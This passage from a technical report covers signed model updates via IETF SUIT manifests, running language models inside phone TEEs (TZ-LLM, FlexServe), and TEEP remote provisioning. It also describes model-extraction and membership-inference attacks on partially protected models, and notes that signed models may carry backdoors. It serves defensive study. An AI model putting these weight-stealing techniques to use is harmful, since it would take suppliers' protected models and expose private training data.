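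*Integration of TinyML and LargeML* (2025) distinguishes firmware updates, which replace the whole software stack, from updates that replace only the model. On a slow radio link of 20 kilobits a second, a 600 KB image takes four minutes to send and a 100 KB model takes 40 seconds. A manifest of a few hundred bytes adds little to either time.

Compiling the model into C code also affects security, because compiled code can do anything the processor allows, while a file of weights is only data. If the camera's model were compiled code, the model supplier could use an update to read the camera's memory or change its firmware, unless the hardware isolated the model from everything else. The permission list would not prevent this, because it controls only which components the supplier can replace during an update.

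Frequent updates also wear out storage. *Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2022) warns that constant writing eventually makes a microcontroller's storage unusable. If a block of flash memory survives 10,000 erasures, a common rating, daily updates would take 27 years to wear it out and hourly updates about 14 months. Wear is therefore a minor concern for a supplier that releases a few models a year, but it matters for a system that retrains continuously.

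### Why the manifest is still a draft

On 3 September 2026, the IETF's page for the SUIT group showed that the manifest had been in the RFC Editor's queue for 554 days, with the status "blocked: Reference Not Received". An RFC can't come out until the documents it depends on are ready, and draft 37 of the manifest lists five other SUIT drafts among them. Four were already in the queue. The fifth, update management, was still under evaluation by the steering group, so it must be the missing reference.

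Those four drafts, and another on network access, were also blocked. Their note, "2nd Generation", means that each depended on a document that was itself blocked, so one unfinished draft was holding up six others.

The update-management draft has moved slowly and then quickly:

- On 12 December 2025, IESG's *Last Call* (2025) invited final comments on version 10.
- In early June 2026, the IETF listed version 11 as waiting for the responsible area director, who had had it for 155 days.
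- In mid-July, the IETF listed version 13 as needing another revision.
- Version 14 followed on 21 July and version 15 on 10 August.
- On 3 September, version 15 was waiting for the area director again.

Many of the recent changes are small and don't affect how a camera installs a model. In version 13, for example, Moran and Takayama advised authors to use simple comparison symbols in notes for human readers. In version 14, they specified five exact symbols for those comparisons.

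The dependency seems to be more about citation than engineering. The update-management features are all optional, so a camera can process a basic manifest without them. The manifest draft refers to them to show how SUIT meets requirements in RFC 9124, such as expiry dates. The group could perhaps have published the manifest sooner by weakening that reference, but the resulting RFC would then have pointed to an unfinished document for some of those requirements.

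For manufacturers, the delay is mostly an inconvenience. They can implement draft 37 now, but they can't cite an RFC number in a contract, and the tags that identify a SUIT envelope and manifest are still marked "suggested". The text can also still change. The manifest went from draft 34 to draft 37 in June 2026, more than a year after it entered the queue. A company that ships cameras before publication should make sure it can also update the software that installs updates.

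### Whether the new model works

A model can pass every check in the camera example and still perform badly. The signature shows who released the model, the digest shows that the file is intact, and the sequence number shows that the manifest isn't older than the last one. None of these checks would detect that the supplier trained the model on poor data or that an attacker hid a backdoor in it before it was signed. Ordinary firmware has the same problem, but developers can review its source code, whereas nobody can tell what a network will do by reading its weights.

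A SUIT manifest could include a simple test of the new model. The specification by Moran and colleagues lets a device run a helper program during an update and then continue with the manifest. The camera's helper could run the new model on 20 stored pictures and write the answers to a file, and the manifest could then have the device check the file's digest against the expected one. This should work on small devices, where the same model on the same runtime usually gives exactly the same output. The test would catch a model that fails on this particular camera, but not a backdoor, because the supplier who signs the model also chooses the expected answers.

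A second signature is probably a better safeguard. A company with a thousand cameras could test the new model on its own recordings and then add its signature to the supplier's envelope. Both signatures cover the same hash of the manifest, so adding the second doesn't invalidate the first. The cameras would need a rule to accept only models with both signatures. The company would still have to decide how well the model must perform, because SUIT provides no tests or thresholds.

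### Large weights in data centres

The manifest's design allows its use for the weights of a large language model. The draft sets no maximum file size, component names can represent file paths, and a capable machine can run commands in parallel. The format can also be used for more than firmware, since the IETF's TEEP protocol uses it to install trusted applications.

Under one of its rules, a device should check that a single update covers all components that depend on each other. This would be particularly useful for large models, whose weights are usually split into many files, because a server that mixed files from two versions would produce nonsense. A manifest with a digest for every file would prevent this. It would also speed up checking, because a server can hash many files at once. A single one-terabyte file would take more than eight minutes to hash at 2 gigabytes a second.

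Even so, nobody appears to have published an example of a data centre distributing large weight files with SUIT. This is probably because SUIT's main advantages, a compact format and very small software to process it, matter little on a server with terabytes of storage. Data centres also have their own tools for distributing and signing files. None of SUIT's standard conditions involves attestation, so the X-ray firm would still need a key broker to decide which server may decrypt its model.

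A server's file system brings risks that a simple microcontroller doesn't have. In their August version, Moran and Takayama warn about symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. If an update writes through such a link, the data could end up outside the area that the update's signer is allowed to change. The device therefore has to check the real destination at the moment it writes.

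### Certifying the updater

The SUIT drafts specify what an updater should do, but a camera maker's code may still contain mistakes, as Supermicro's did. GlobalPlatform's *SESIP Profile for Code Update Mechanism* sets out the security features an updater needs and what an evaluator must do to assess them. GlobalPlatform released a draft for public review in August 2024 and a second review draft in February 2025.

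A manufacturer can use the profile by itself, but GlobalPlatform expects most manufacturers to combine it with the profile of a larger platform. This suits small devices because a camera maker, for example, often gets its bootloader and update code from a chip supplier. An evaluation under this profile could give a buyer better evidence than a manufacturer's own claim to meet SP 800-193.

The profile covers code updates, and a separate file of weights is arguably data. A camera maker that wants its model updates evaluated would therefore need to check that the evaluation includes the model component, with its permissions and rollback counter. The evaluator would assess the update mechanism, so the supplier would remain responsible for the accuracy of each new model.

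GlobalPlatform is also aligning SESIP with PSA Certified, to make certification cheaper and simpler for manufacturers.

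## Running a language model inside a phone's protected area: GlobalPlatform's TEE

A supplier can encrypt a model for delivery, but the device has to decrypt it before running it. On a phone, the decrypted weights sit in memory that the operating system can read, so anyone who takes control of the operating system, including the phone's owner, can copy them. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that most mobile apps leave their models unprotected and that the others encrypt only the model file.

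Phone makers sized the TEE for small jobs such as managing keys and checking fingerprints, which makes it hard to hide a language model there. A mid-sized model needs about 8 GB of memory and a fast accelerator.

Suppose a company sells a note-taking app that uses the company's own language model to summarise customers' private notes. The company wants to keep the model's weights secret, and customers want to keep their notes secret. A TEE protects the weights better than it protects the notes.

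### Two operating systems and the interfaces between them

GlobalPlatform's architecture divides a phone's software into two environments. An ordinary operating system such as Android runs the user's apps in the *rich execution environment*, and a much smaller trusted operating system runs trusted applications in the *trusted execution environment* (TEE). On most phones, Arm's TrustZone separates the two in hardware. The processor switches between a "normal world" and a "secure world", and a memory controller prevents the normal world from reading secure memory.

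An ordinary app uses the TEE Client API to reach a trusted application inside the TEE. The trusted application uses the functions in GlobalPlatform's *TEE Internal Core API Specification*, including those for cryptography, storage and time. GlobalPlatform published the first version of the specification in December 2011 and version 1.4 in 2026.

The Internal Core API includes *trusted storage*, where a trusted application can save a key or other data as an object. The TEE typically encrypts the object before writing it to flash memory. The ordinary operating system may be able to delete the object but can't read it. A language model is too large to store easily this way, but the encrypted model can stay in the ordinary file system while trusted storage holds its decryption key, which is only a few dozen bytes.

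Version 1.4 adds optional support for quantum-resistant algorithms, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It also allows a TEE to describe every program in the chain of calls to a trusted application. A trusted application running a language model could then distinguish a request that originated in the notes app from one that another program sent through the notes app.

### One call from an app to the model

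If the model runs as a trusted application, a request to summarise a note goes roughly as follows:

1. The app calls `TEEC_InitializeContext` to connect to the phone's TEE.
2. It calls `TEEC_OpenSession` with the trusted application's identifier. The TEE checks the application's signature and loads it, and the application can accept or refuse the caller.
3. The app puts the note in a buffer of shared memory, which both worlds can read. It then calls `TEEC_InvokeCommand` with a command number and up to four parameters, one of which points to the buffer.
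4. A driver in the ordinary operating system executes a special instruction that switches the processor to the secure world, where the trusted operating system passes on the command.
5. The trusted application copies the note into secure memory, runs the model, and writes the summary to the shared buffer.
6. The processor switches back, and the app reads the summary and closes the session.

GlobalPlatform standardises the calls that send commands to a trusted application, but not what the commands mean. Command 1 might mean "summarise" in one application and "delete all keys" in another, so each developer has to document its own commands.

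The note and the summary pass through memory that the ordinary operating system can read. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a compromised operating system can therefore steal or alter an ordinary app's requests and answers, although the weights stay protected. The customer's notes would be safe only if the program that sends them were also a trusted application.

### Why a language model doesn't fit

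Wang and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, first measured the effect of simply moving a model into the TEE. They used a development board with 16 GB of memory and ran Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, on a 512-token prompt (a token is a word or part of a word).

Getting the model ready took 11.6 seconds, including 2.3 to start the software, up to 4.2 to obtain secure memory and 0.9 to decrypt the weights. That leaves about 4 seconds for reading the file. Processing the prompt then took another 164 seconds, because only the main processor was available inside the TEE.

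The memory delay comes from TrustZone's memory controller, which can protect only eight regions, each one unbroken block. Phone makers usually reserve a small block when the phone starts. Reserving 8 GB permanently would leave too little memory for other programs. When Wu and colleagues tried it on a similar board, a database's throughput fell from 1,546 to 883 transactions a second. If the TEE instead reserves memory only when needed, the operating system has to move other programs' data to clear a large enough block.

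Processing takes a long time because the model runs without the neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for the arithmetic in neural networks. Ordinary apps use the NPU for jobs such as improving photos, so phone makers assign it to the normal world. A second complete driver in the TEE would let the two worlds share the NPU, but on this board it would add an estimated 60,000 lines of code that everyone has to trust. Each handover between the drivers would also take 32 milliseconds.

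### How TZ-LLM loads the weights and shares the NPU

A language model uses its weights in a fixed order, one layer after another, so TZ-LLM, Wang and colleagues' system, fetches and decrypts the next layers while the current one runs. For a model with 32 layers that each took 100 milliseconds to load and 100 to run, this overlap would cut the total time from 6.4 seconds to 3.3.

The secure block grows at one end as layers arrive. After the model answers, TZ-LLM releases memory from the same end, so the block stays contiguous. The first layers are released last, which is useful because the next request uses them first.

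TZ-LLM also avoids an extra copy of the weights. The ordinary file system writes the encrypted weights straight into the new memory while it is still unprotected. The TEE then closes that memory to the normal world and decrypts the weights in place.

For the NPU, Wang and colleagues split the driver. The ordinary driver still handles scheduling and power, and a new driver of about 1,000 lines in the TEE starts the secure jobs. Each secure job has an empty "shadow" job in the ordinary queue. When the shadow job's turn comes, the TEE takes over:

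1. It blocks the normal world from the NPU's controls and redirects the NPU's completion signals to itself.
2. It waits for any job already running to finish.
3. It gives the NPU access to secure memory and starts the secure job.

If the third step came before the second, a malicious job still running could copy the weights into ordinary memory. The TEE also numbers its jobs so that the ordinary driver can't repeat or reorder them without detection.

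### The measured cost of protection

Wang and colleagues tested four models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on three sets of realistic prompts. The delay below is the average time until the first token of the answer for each model and set of prompts. They measured the speed of generating the remaining tokens with a fixed prompt length.

| TZ-LLM compared with | Delay | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
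| A simple version in the TEE | 76.1% to 90.9% shorter | 0.9% to 23.2% faster |
| An unprotected model loaded from flash for each request | 5.2% to 28.3% longer | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |
| An unprotected model already in memory | 8.1% to 21.2% longer on two sets, with an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on the third | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |

Protection adds fairly little delay if the notes app already loads the model for each request. If the app instead keeps the model in memory, customers would notice the slowdown, especially with short prompts, where loading takes up most of the time. TZ-LLM can keep some of the weights in secure memory between requests, which shortens the delay but leaves less memory for other apps.

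The slowdown was worse than average with 128-token prompts, where the delay was 22.2% to 55.3% longer than for the unprotected model loaded from flash. With very short prompts, decryption can happen while the file is still loading from flash, and with long ones it can happen while the NPU is busy. With medium prompts, less of the decryption can overlap with either.

Other apps pay something too. Scores on Geekbench, a general performance test, fell by up to 6.7% while the model was processing a prompt.

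### A 2026 successor with a different memory design

FlexServe comes from the same institute and shares two authors with TZ-LLM. It uses the processor's virtualisation features to avoid moving memory around. A small monitor beneath the ordinary operating system can hide any individual page of memory from that system, so the pages don't have to form one block. Wu and colleagues obtained 8 GB in 0.57 seconds this way, compared with 6.44 seconds for a single block. FlexServe also reuses the ordinary NPU driver in an isolated area and switches the NPU over in 0.21 milliseconds.

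On average, FlexServe produced its first token 10.05 times as fast as a simple TrustZone version and 2.44 times as fast as an improved version that used the NPU and overlapped loading with computation. The improved version resembles TZ-LLM, but Wu and colleagues didn't report running TZ-LLM itself. After the first token, FlexServe was on average 3.01% slower than an unprotected model.

Wang and colleagues had rejected page-by-page protection. In their tests, it slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst, even when no model was running. They also objected that it doesn't by itself stop other hardware in the phone from reading the protected pages directly.

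FlexServe addresses both objections. Its monitor removes the hidden pages from the devices' own memory maps. It also switches the protection off when the model is idle, and takes about 3 milliseconds to check itself and switch it back on. But the monitor has about 4,500 lines of code, and the secrecy of the weights depends on all of them. TZ-LLM added only 112 lines to the trusted operating system and runs its NPU driver separately at a lower privilege level. FlexServe is probably the better design for a phone that runs several models, but TZ-LLM is easier to audit.

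Neither would be easy for the notes company to adopt. The board's NPU maker supplies closed software that runs a whole model as a black box, so Wu and colleagues had to rely on a community project that had reverse-engineered the chip. Their design also requires the phone maker to sign the trusted application. The IETF's TEEP protocol covers remote installation, but the company would still need permission to install.

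Android's protected virtual machines are an alternative to TrustZone. ASGARD, another research system, runs neural networks in one and gives that virtual machine direct access to the NPU. Wu and colleagues object that the virtual machine needs its own operating system, which takes up memory the model could use. That loss matters on a phone, though a phone maker might accept it to avoid building something like FlexServe.

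### The earlier approach of protecting only some layers

Before TZ-LLM, researchers often avoided the memory problem by putting only part of a model in the TEE. DarkneTZ (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known example for image-recognition models. It gives the typical secure memory of a small device as around 16 MB. Llama-3-8B needs roughly 500 times as much.

In DarkneTZ, an ordinary app runs the model's first layers and passes their output through shared memory to a trusted application, which runs the rest. Mo and colleagues hid the last layers because they reveal the most about the training data. They tested the design against *membership inference*, an attack that tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. When only the final layer was hidden, the attack did no better than guessing, and the overhead was 3%.

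That result did not hold against a better-prepared attacker. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested DarkneTZ and four other partial schemes against an attacker who also has a public model of the same design. The attacker copies the exposed layers into the public model, then trains it on a small number of the protected model's outputs.

For one network, ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 image set, the stolen copies had the following accuracy:

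| Protection | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.91% |
| DarkneTZ, with the last layer hidden | 87.55% |
| Whole model in the TEE | 19.88% |

Across 12 combinations of model and data, copies made of models protected by DarkneTZ were on average 3.92 times as accurate as copies made when the whole model was hidden. With no protection, they were 4.28 times as accurate. Membership inference succeeded about 64% of the time against DarkneTZ, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues say this happens because all five schemes divide a model after training it on private data, by which time private information has spread through every layer. Their own scheme, TEESlice, leaves a public model outside the TEE and trains only small private additions to run inside it.

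Newer partial schemes for language models disguise the exposed weights. The TEE might reorder the columns of a weight matrix and multiply each by a secret number, let the accelerator do the heavy arithmetic, and then undo the changes in the result. This takes little computation, but an attacker can match the disguised columns to similar ones in the public model the company started from, because multiplying a column by a number doesn't hide its direction. For example, multiplying (2, 4) by 3 gives (6, 12), which points in the same direction.

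Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, used this kind of leak to build close copies of models protected by several recent schemes. They also propose a stronger disguise, but they tested it only against their own existing attack and don't claim it is secure in general. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes another attack, which recovers all the weights from a design that reuses a fixed set of random noise. Given these attacks, a company with valuable weights should prefer to keep the whole model inside the TEE, even though this uses more memory.

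### What GlobalPlatform supplied and what the researchers built

FlexServe shows the division of work most clearly because it opens sessions with GlobalPlatform's `TEEC_OpenSession` and runs on OP-TEE, an open-source trusted operating system.

| Need | Available from GlobalPlatform's interfaces | Built by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the model from an app | Sessions, commands and shared memory | The model's own commands |
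| Protecting the model's key | Trusted storage and cryptography | Loading and decrypting the weights layer by layer |
| Gigabytes of secure memory | Allocation from whatever the TEE already has | TZ-LLM's growing block and FlexServe's hidden pages |
| Using the NPU | General functions for peripherals | TZ-LLM's split driver and FlexServe's isolated driver |
| Proving where an answer came from | Signing functions | FlexServe's signed record of the request and response |

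GlobalPlatform therefore supplied the way into the protected area and the tools for handling keys, but the researchers had to solve nearly all the problems that a language model poses and a payment app doesn't. Both teams wrote their own code to control the NPU. The closest thing to accelerator support in the Internal Core API is its Peripheral API. In 2021, GlobalPlatform made the Peripheral API's wording more general where it had referred specifically to secure user interfaces. Version 1.4's list of changes doesn't mention accelerators.

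AMD's *TEE/Global Platform* (2024) is a partial counterexample. It describes how an ordinary program can reach the AI Engine, an accelerator in some of AMD's adaptable chips, when the chip's designer has made the engine a secure device. The program opens a session with a trusted application and sends it commands. The trusted application contains the AI Engine's driver and carries out the commands.

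So the standard calls are enough to reach an accelerator, at least when it is permanently assigned to the secure side, but AMD must still supply the driver and define the commands. A phone maker that copied this arrangement would have to send every photo app's NPU jobs through the TEE and run the large NPU driver there, which TZ-LLM and FlexServe both avoid. AMD lists complexity, maintenance and extra switching between environments as disadvantages. Its manual describes what developers can do but gives no performance measurements.

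### GlobalPlatform's plans and members

In 2026, GlobalPlatform published plans for a next generation of its TEE specifications, called TEE Core 2.0, and a "Micro-TEE" for a wider range of devices. Work on requirements for cars has already begun. The committee also plans more work on attestation for AI and for software agents, and GlobalPlatform has joined a UN telecommunications group on the identity of agents. The annual report gives each of these only a sentence or two and no dates, so a company that wants to protect a language model on next year's phones shouldn't wait for them.

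Pavona, an open-source chip project that GlobalPlatform launched in 2026, offers reference designs and ready-made chip components with quantum-resistant cryptography, for uses from small connected devices to AI data centres. Its founding members include Meta, Qualcomm, the AI chip maker Tenstorrent and the University of Oxford. Pavona could give chip makers a security component that outsiders can inspect, much as Caliptra does, but a secure component elsewhere on the chip wouldn't by itself solve the problem of sharing an NPU.

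GlobalPlatform counts more than 5 billion smartphones that use its TEEs, so the basic interfaces are widely available. But most of those phones probably couldn't run a language model in the TEE without changes like those in TZ-LLM or FlexServe.

GlobalPlatform's 2026 member list includes Apple, Arm, Google, Qualcomm and Samsung as full members and Meta as an observer. It doesn't include NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Microsoft or Amazon. That membership helps explain why GlobalPlatform's TEE work centres on phones and connected devices, and why its specifications are little used to attest GPU servers.

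The list explains less about phones. Apple, Google, Qualcomm and Samsung are all members and design phone chips with neural accelerators (NPUs), so GlobalPlatform already has the expertise to standardise access to them. These companies may see little reason to do so, because each controls its own chips and drivers and can protect its own models without a common interface. An outside developer like the notes company would gain the most from such an interface. Companies that aren't on the list can also use the specifications, as AMD's manual shows.

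## Installing a protected application remotely: the IETF's TEEP protocol

The notes company could write a trusted application for its language model and still be unable to install it on a customer's phone. It doesn't own the phones, and an app store normally delivers software only to the ordinary operating system. The company has to get the application, its keys and the model into the TEE, and it wants proof that the TEE is genuine before sending any weights. The phone has to check whether the company may install anything there, because secure memory is scarce.

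Each phone maker could build its own system for installing protected applications remotely, but the company would then have to support all of them. The IETF's Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (TEEP) protocol is meant to provide a single system instead. *Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (TEEP) Architecture* (Pei, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9397, describes the parties and their duties. *Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (TEEP) Protocol* (Tschofenig, Pei and colleagues, 2026, draft 26) defines the messages.

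### The parties and whom each must trust

The central party is the *Trusted Application Manager* (TAM), a server that installs, updates and deletes software in the TEEs of many devices. Inside each TEE, a program called the *TEEP Agent* carries out the TAM's instructions. The agent usually can't reach the network itself, so a *TEEP Broker*, an ordinary program outside the TEE, passes messages between the agent and the TAM.

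The notes company is the *signer*. It signs its application with a key that the TEE accepts and gives the signed application to a TAM, because signers never contact devices directly. The *device administrator*, which in a company might be the IT department, decides which TAMs and signers a device will accept.

| Party | Whom it has to trust | What the trust rests on |
|---|---|---|
| TEEP Agent | The TAM | The TAM's key leads back to a key already stored in the device |
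| TEE | The signer | The signature on the application's manifest |
| TAM | The agent and its TEE | An attestation result from a verifier the TAM trusts |
| Signer | The TAM | The TAM's promise to check devices before sending anything |
| Device administrator | The approved TAMs and signers | The administrator's own judgement |

An attacker who controls the broker can drop, delay or repeat messages but can't change them undetected, because the TAM and the agent sign everything they send.

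Anyone may run a TAM, but a device accepts commands only from TAMs whose keys trace back to its *trust anchors*, the public keys it accepts as authorities. Pei and colleagues expect a TAM's operator to arrange this with device makers or mobile networks, or to have administrators add the key later. On most phones the maker controls what goes into the TEE, so the notes company would still have to negotiate with each maker. TEEP could save it some engineering but probably not much negotiation.

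### The five messages

A normal installation uses four of TEEP's five messages:

1. The TAM sends a **QueryRequest**. A number in it shows what the TAM wants to know, with 1 for attestation, 2 for a list of installed components, 4 for supported extensions and 8 for reports on earlier updates. A TAM that wants attestation and the list sends 3. It also includes a nonce, called the challenge.
2. The agent checks the TAM's signature and replies with a **QueryResponse**. This contains the attestation evidence and the list of installed components. It can also name components that an app on the phone has asked for, and others that no app needs any more.
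3. The TAM sends an **Update**, which contains one or more SUIT manifests to install and a list of any to remove.
4. The agent carries out the manifests and returns **Success**, usually with a report on what it did.

The agent sends the fifth message, **Error**, in place of either of its replies when something goes wrong. The message has 11 possible codes. One means that the fault is temporary and the TAM may try again soon, and another means that a manifest failed.

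Between steps 2 and 3, the TAM forwards the evidence to a verifier, as in the background-check pattern. TEEP doesn't define this exchange, and the TAM doesn't need to interpret the evidence. As in the NIST demonstration, a public key ties the result to one device. The result must contain a hash of the agent's key, and the TAM checks that it matches the key that signed the QueryResponse. The TAM can also return the result in the Update to the phone, which can then use it as a passport elsewhere.

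If attestation fails, the TAM may try to repair the phone by updating its firmware or the agent, but only if it manages those components. On a phone whose maker runs a separate TAM for the firmware, the notes company's TAM can only return an error code and wait for the maker to act.

An Update message has two kinds of signature. The TAM's signature authorises the installation, and the agent checks it when the message arrives. The signer's signature, inside each manifest, authorises the software to run, and the TEE may check it again every time the software starts. Stealing a TAM's key therefore isn't enough to let an attacker run their own code, unless the TAM can also change the list of signers the TEE accepts.

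Attestation can also go from the TAM to the agent. An agent may require evidence of what software the TAM is running before it answers, and the TAM then sends that evidence in a second QueryRequest. This could be useful to a hospital that lets an outside company manage its devices.

The agent sends a Success message only after finishing the installation, which may take hours if the phone is waiting for Wi-Fi. Tschofenig and colleagues therefore recommend that a TAM keep its record of an open request for at least several hours.

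Draft 26 still has a mistake in its rules for the passport pattern, in which the phone presents a result it already has. According to the section on freshness, the TAM puts its random number in the token field. But the definition of that field forbids a token whenever the TAM asks for attestation, and the alternative, the challenge field, must be absent in the passport pattern. Read literally, the rules leave no field for the number. A timestamp would avoid the problem, but supporting one is optional. The intended meaning is fairly clear, and an editor could correct the text in a sentence or two.

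### A model encrypted for one phone

Suppose the notes company's trusted application, the "summariser", is 2 MB and its model is 8 GB. TEEP treats the two as separate components, each with its own manifest. Tschofenig and colleagues give one example in which an encrypted settings file depends on an application, and another in which a manifest contains a download address. The notes company can combine these two techniques.

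Encrypting 8 GB separately for every customer would be wasteful. The company instead encrypts the model once, with a random key K, and then encrypts only K for each phone. If PK_A is the public key of phone A's TEE, the company produces:

encrypted model = Encrypt(K, model)

wrapped key for phone A = Wrap(PK_A, K)

The encrypted model is the same for everybody and can sit on an ordinary download server. The wrapped key is a few dozen bytes long and goes into phone A's manifest for the model. The installation then runs as follows:

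1. The customer installs the notes app, and its installer asks the agent for the summariser. The agent has the broker contact the TAM.
2. The TAM sends a QueryRequest for attestation and the list of components.
3. Phone A's QueryResponse contains its evidence, an empty list of installed components and the request for the summariser.
4. The TAM obtains a good result from the verifier and asks the company for phone A's model manifest.
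5. The TAM sends an Update with that manifest, which names the summariser's manifest as a dependency.
6. The agent checks the signatures and downloads both files. The TEE recovers K with its private key, decrypts the model and installs the two components.
7. The agent returns Success.

If someone copies the encrypted model and phone A's manifest to phone B, phone B can't recover K. An attacker who controls phone A's ordinary operating system can't either, as long as the TEE protects its private key.

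The company must be sure that PK_A belongs to a real TEE. The QueryResponse has no dedicated field for an encryption key, so the company has to get the key from the attestation evidence or from the phone maker. If it accepts any key the TAM passes on, a dishonest TAM can supply its own key and read the model. A company that doesn't run its own TAM should therefore check the attestation result itself before wrapping K.

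Phone A's wrapped key is inside a signed manifest, so a company with a million customers has to sign a million manifests. This takes little computation, but the signing key has to be available to an online server, where it's easier to steal than a key kept offline. The draft also lets the TAM sign and encrypt such data, which keeps the company's own key offline but requires the company to trust the TAM with K.

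Some months later the company releases a better model. It encrypts the new model with a new key and gives the manifest a higher sequence number:

1. The TAM sends another QueryRequest, and phone A reports the summariser and the old model.
2. The TAM sends an Update containing only the new model's manifest.
3. The agent finds that it already has the summariser, so it downloads and installs only the model.

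If the broker later repeats the first Update to bring back the old model, the agent rejects it because of its lower sequence number.

Keeping the components separate saves only 2 MB here, but it lets the company fix a bug in the summariser later without sending 8 GB again. The app store could also deliver the encrypted model with the rest of the app. The agent would then report that it already has the file, and the TAM would send only the manifest that authorises its use.

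The scheme is less dependable for removing a model. A TAM can send a phone a command to delete a component when a subscription ends, but a customer who controls the ordinary operating system can stop the broker from delivering it. The TAM then won't receive a Success message, but it can do little beyond refusing to send that phone anything new. The company could have the summariser check in with a server every week and stop working if it can't.

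### From GlobalPlatform's framework to an approved draft

Before the IETF started work on TEEP, GlobalPlatform had its own method, the TEE Management Framework, which divides a TEE into *security domains*. Each domain has its own authority, such as a bank, which can manage the domain's applications without affecting anyone else's. The Open Trust Protocol, which Arm, Symantec, Intercede and Solacia announced in 2016, offered a simpler exchange of signed messages. GlobalPlatform later published a version of it for use with the TEE Management Framework.

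The companies also took the Open Trust Protocol to the IETF. The IESG asked for comments on the proposed TEEP working group on 23 February 2018 (*WG Review*, 2018). The IESG's approval notice says the draft was adopted in December 2017, before the group formally existed, so that date may refer to informal agreement. The group first worked on the Open Trust Protocol, whose last IETF version is from May 2019, and then replaced it with TEEP.

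The main difference between the two protocols is that the Open Trust Protocol defined its own formats for attestation and for managing applications, while TEEP uses the IETF's attestation formats and SUIT manifests. TEEP also replaced a text encoding with a more compact binary one. The working group simplified TEEP by removing the management of security domains from the base protocol, but competing suppliers on one device now depend on the TEE itself to keep their applications apart.

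Relying on SUIT saved the working group from designing an update format but tied its timetable to SUIT's. The working group had planned to send the protocol to the steering group (IESG) by March 2021, but the final call for comments ended more than four years later, on 20 October 2025. The IESG's voting record, IETF's *Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (TEEP) Protocol* (2026), shows that three members raised blocking objections in February 2026 and withdrew them after revisions. The IESG approved draft 26 on 6 March, and the working group closed three days later (IETF, *Concluded WG Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (teep)*).

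The protocol then joined the RFC Editor's queue. The IETF listed its status as "EDIT" after 67 days there and as "blocked" after 94 days, in early June. The same unfinished draft that is delaying the SUIT manifest probably caused the block. According to *References from draft-ietf-teep-protocol*, TEEP formally depends on SUIT's drafts on update reports and multiple trust domains. Both drafts were still blocked on 3 September, so the TEEP RFC can't have appeared by then.

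A companion draft on sending TEEP messages over HTTP had been in the queue much longer, for 1,121 days by June 2026.

### Working code and what its developers found

The IESG's approval notice cites several open-source implementations, which their developers tested against each other at IETF hackathons. They include a TAM server, an agent with a sample application, and C code for reading and writing TEEP messages. The notice names no phone maker, cloud provider or AI company that uses TEEP in a product. People at Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom helped write draft 26, but that is weak evidence of their employers' plans.

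The most active developers in 2026 appear to be at SECOM, a Japanese security company. *TEEP Agent / TAM / Verifier demo for IETF 125 Hackathon* (Takayama, 2026) describes their demonstration, in which an agent receives YOLOv8, an AI model that detects objects in images, and runs it inside an Intel SGX enclave. The program arrives as WebAssembly, a portable code format. A SUIT manifest controls the installation, and the TAM receives the result in a SUIT report.

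The demonstration used SGX's simulation mode, which imitates an enclave in software and gives no hardware protection. It shows that the messages and formats work together, but it doesn't test whether TEEP can keep a model secret.

Implementing TEEP on real TEEs has proved harder, because an agent has to manage other applications and not every TEE lets one application do that. Miyazawa, Zenba and colleagues (2026), in *TEEP Agents on Real Heterogeneous TEEs*, report that an SGX enclave can't manage other enclaves. On OP-TEE, they could let the agent manage other applications by building the agent into the trusted operating system, but this adds to the code that everyone on the device has to trust.

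Miyazawa and colleagues got around the SGX problem by running everything in one enclave. The enclave contains a WebAssembly runtime, the program that executes WebAssembly code, which loads each application as a module. In their first version the agent was part of the runtime. In the revised version it is a signed module with special privileges, so the same agent could run on different TEEs. This design puts competing suppliers' modules in the same enclave, where only the runtime keeps them apart. Miyazawa and colleagues have also left the signing and authorisation of ordinary modules for future work, and a supplier with valuable weights would need that first.

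Takayama, Miyazawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Hackathon Report* that TEEP leaves much of the attestation check to whoever builds the TAM. They list ten things their TAM had to do before it could provision an application. About half are general, such as checking the evidence's signature and whether the platform is up to date, and could move to a shared verifier. The others are specific to TEEP, such as confirming that a measurement belongs to an agent the TAM recognises. Two TAMs that follow the protocol could therefore reach different conclusions about the same phone.

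### Why clouds may not need it

RFC 9397 includes cloud servers among TEEP's use cases, but the NIST demonstration released a model's key to a confidential virtual machine without using TEEP. On a cloud server, an attested image and a key broker provide most of the functions that TEEP provides on a phone.

| Task | TEEP on a phone | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what may run | Device administrator or maker | Tenant |
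| Delivering the software | SUIT manifest in an Update | Image that the tenant chooses |
| Checking before release | TAM asks a verifier | Key broker asks a verifier |
| Changing the model | TAM replaces one component | Tenant loads a new file or starts a new machine |
| Removing it | TAM orders its deletion | Tenant shuts the machine down |

Much of TEEP deals with permission, because several suppliers may want to use a phone's TEE, which belongs to somebody else. A confidential virtual machine has one tenant, who controls everything inside it, so no agent has to decide whose software to admit. The tenant also built the image, so they don't need to ask what is already installed.

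Pei and colleagues accept a similar limit, writing that ordinary distribution methods are enough for a TEE that only checks and loads signed applications from untrusted storage. They also propose TEEP only where no other suitable standard, such as the Open Trust Protocol, is already in use. The X-ray firm has one program on one rented server, so it would gain almost nothing from running a TAM.

### Devices with several competing suppliers

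TEEP makes more sense for equipment that stays in the field for years and runs software from companies that don't trust each other. Suppose a hospital group owns bedside monitors from four manufacturers, each with a different TEE. The group wants every monitor to run models from three suppliers: one to detect irregular heartbeats, one to predict falls and one to warn of sepsis. The suppliers compete in other markets and don't want the hospital group or each other to copy their weights.

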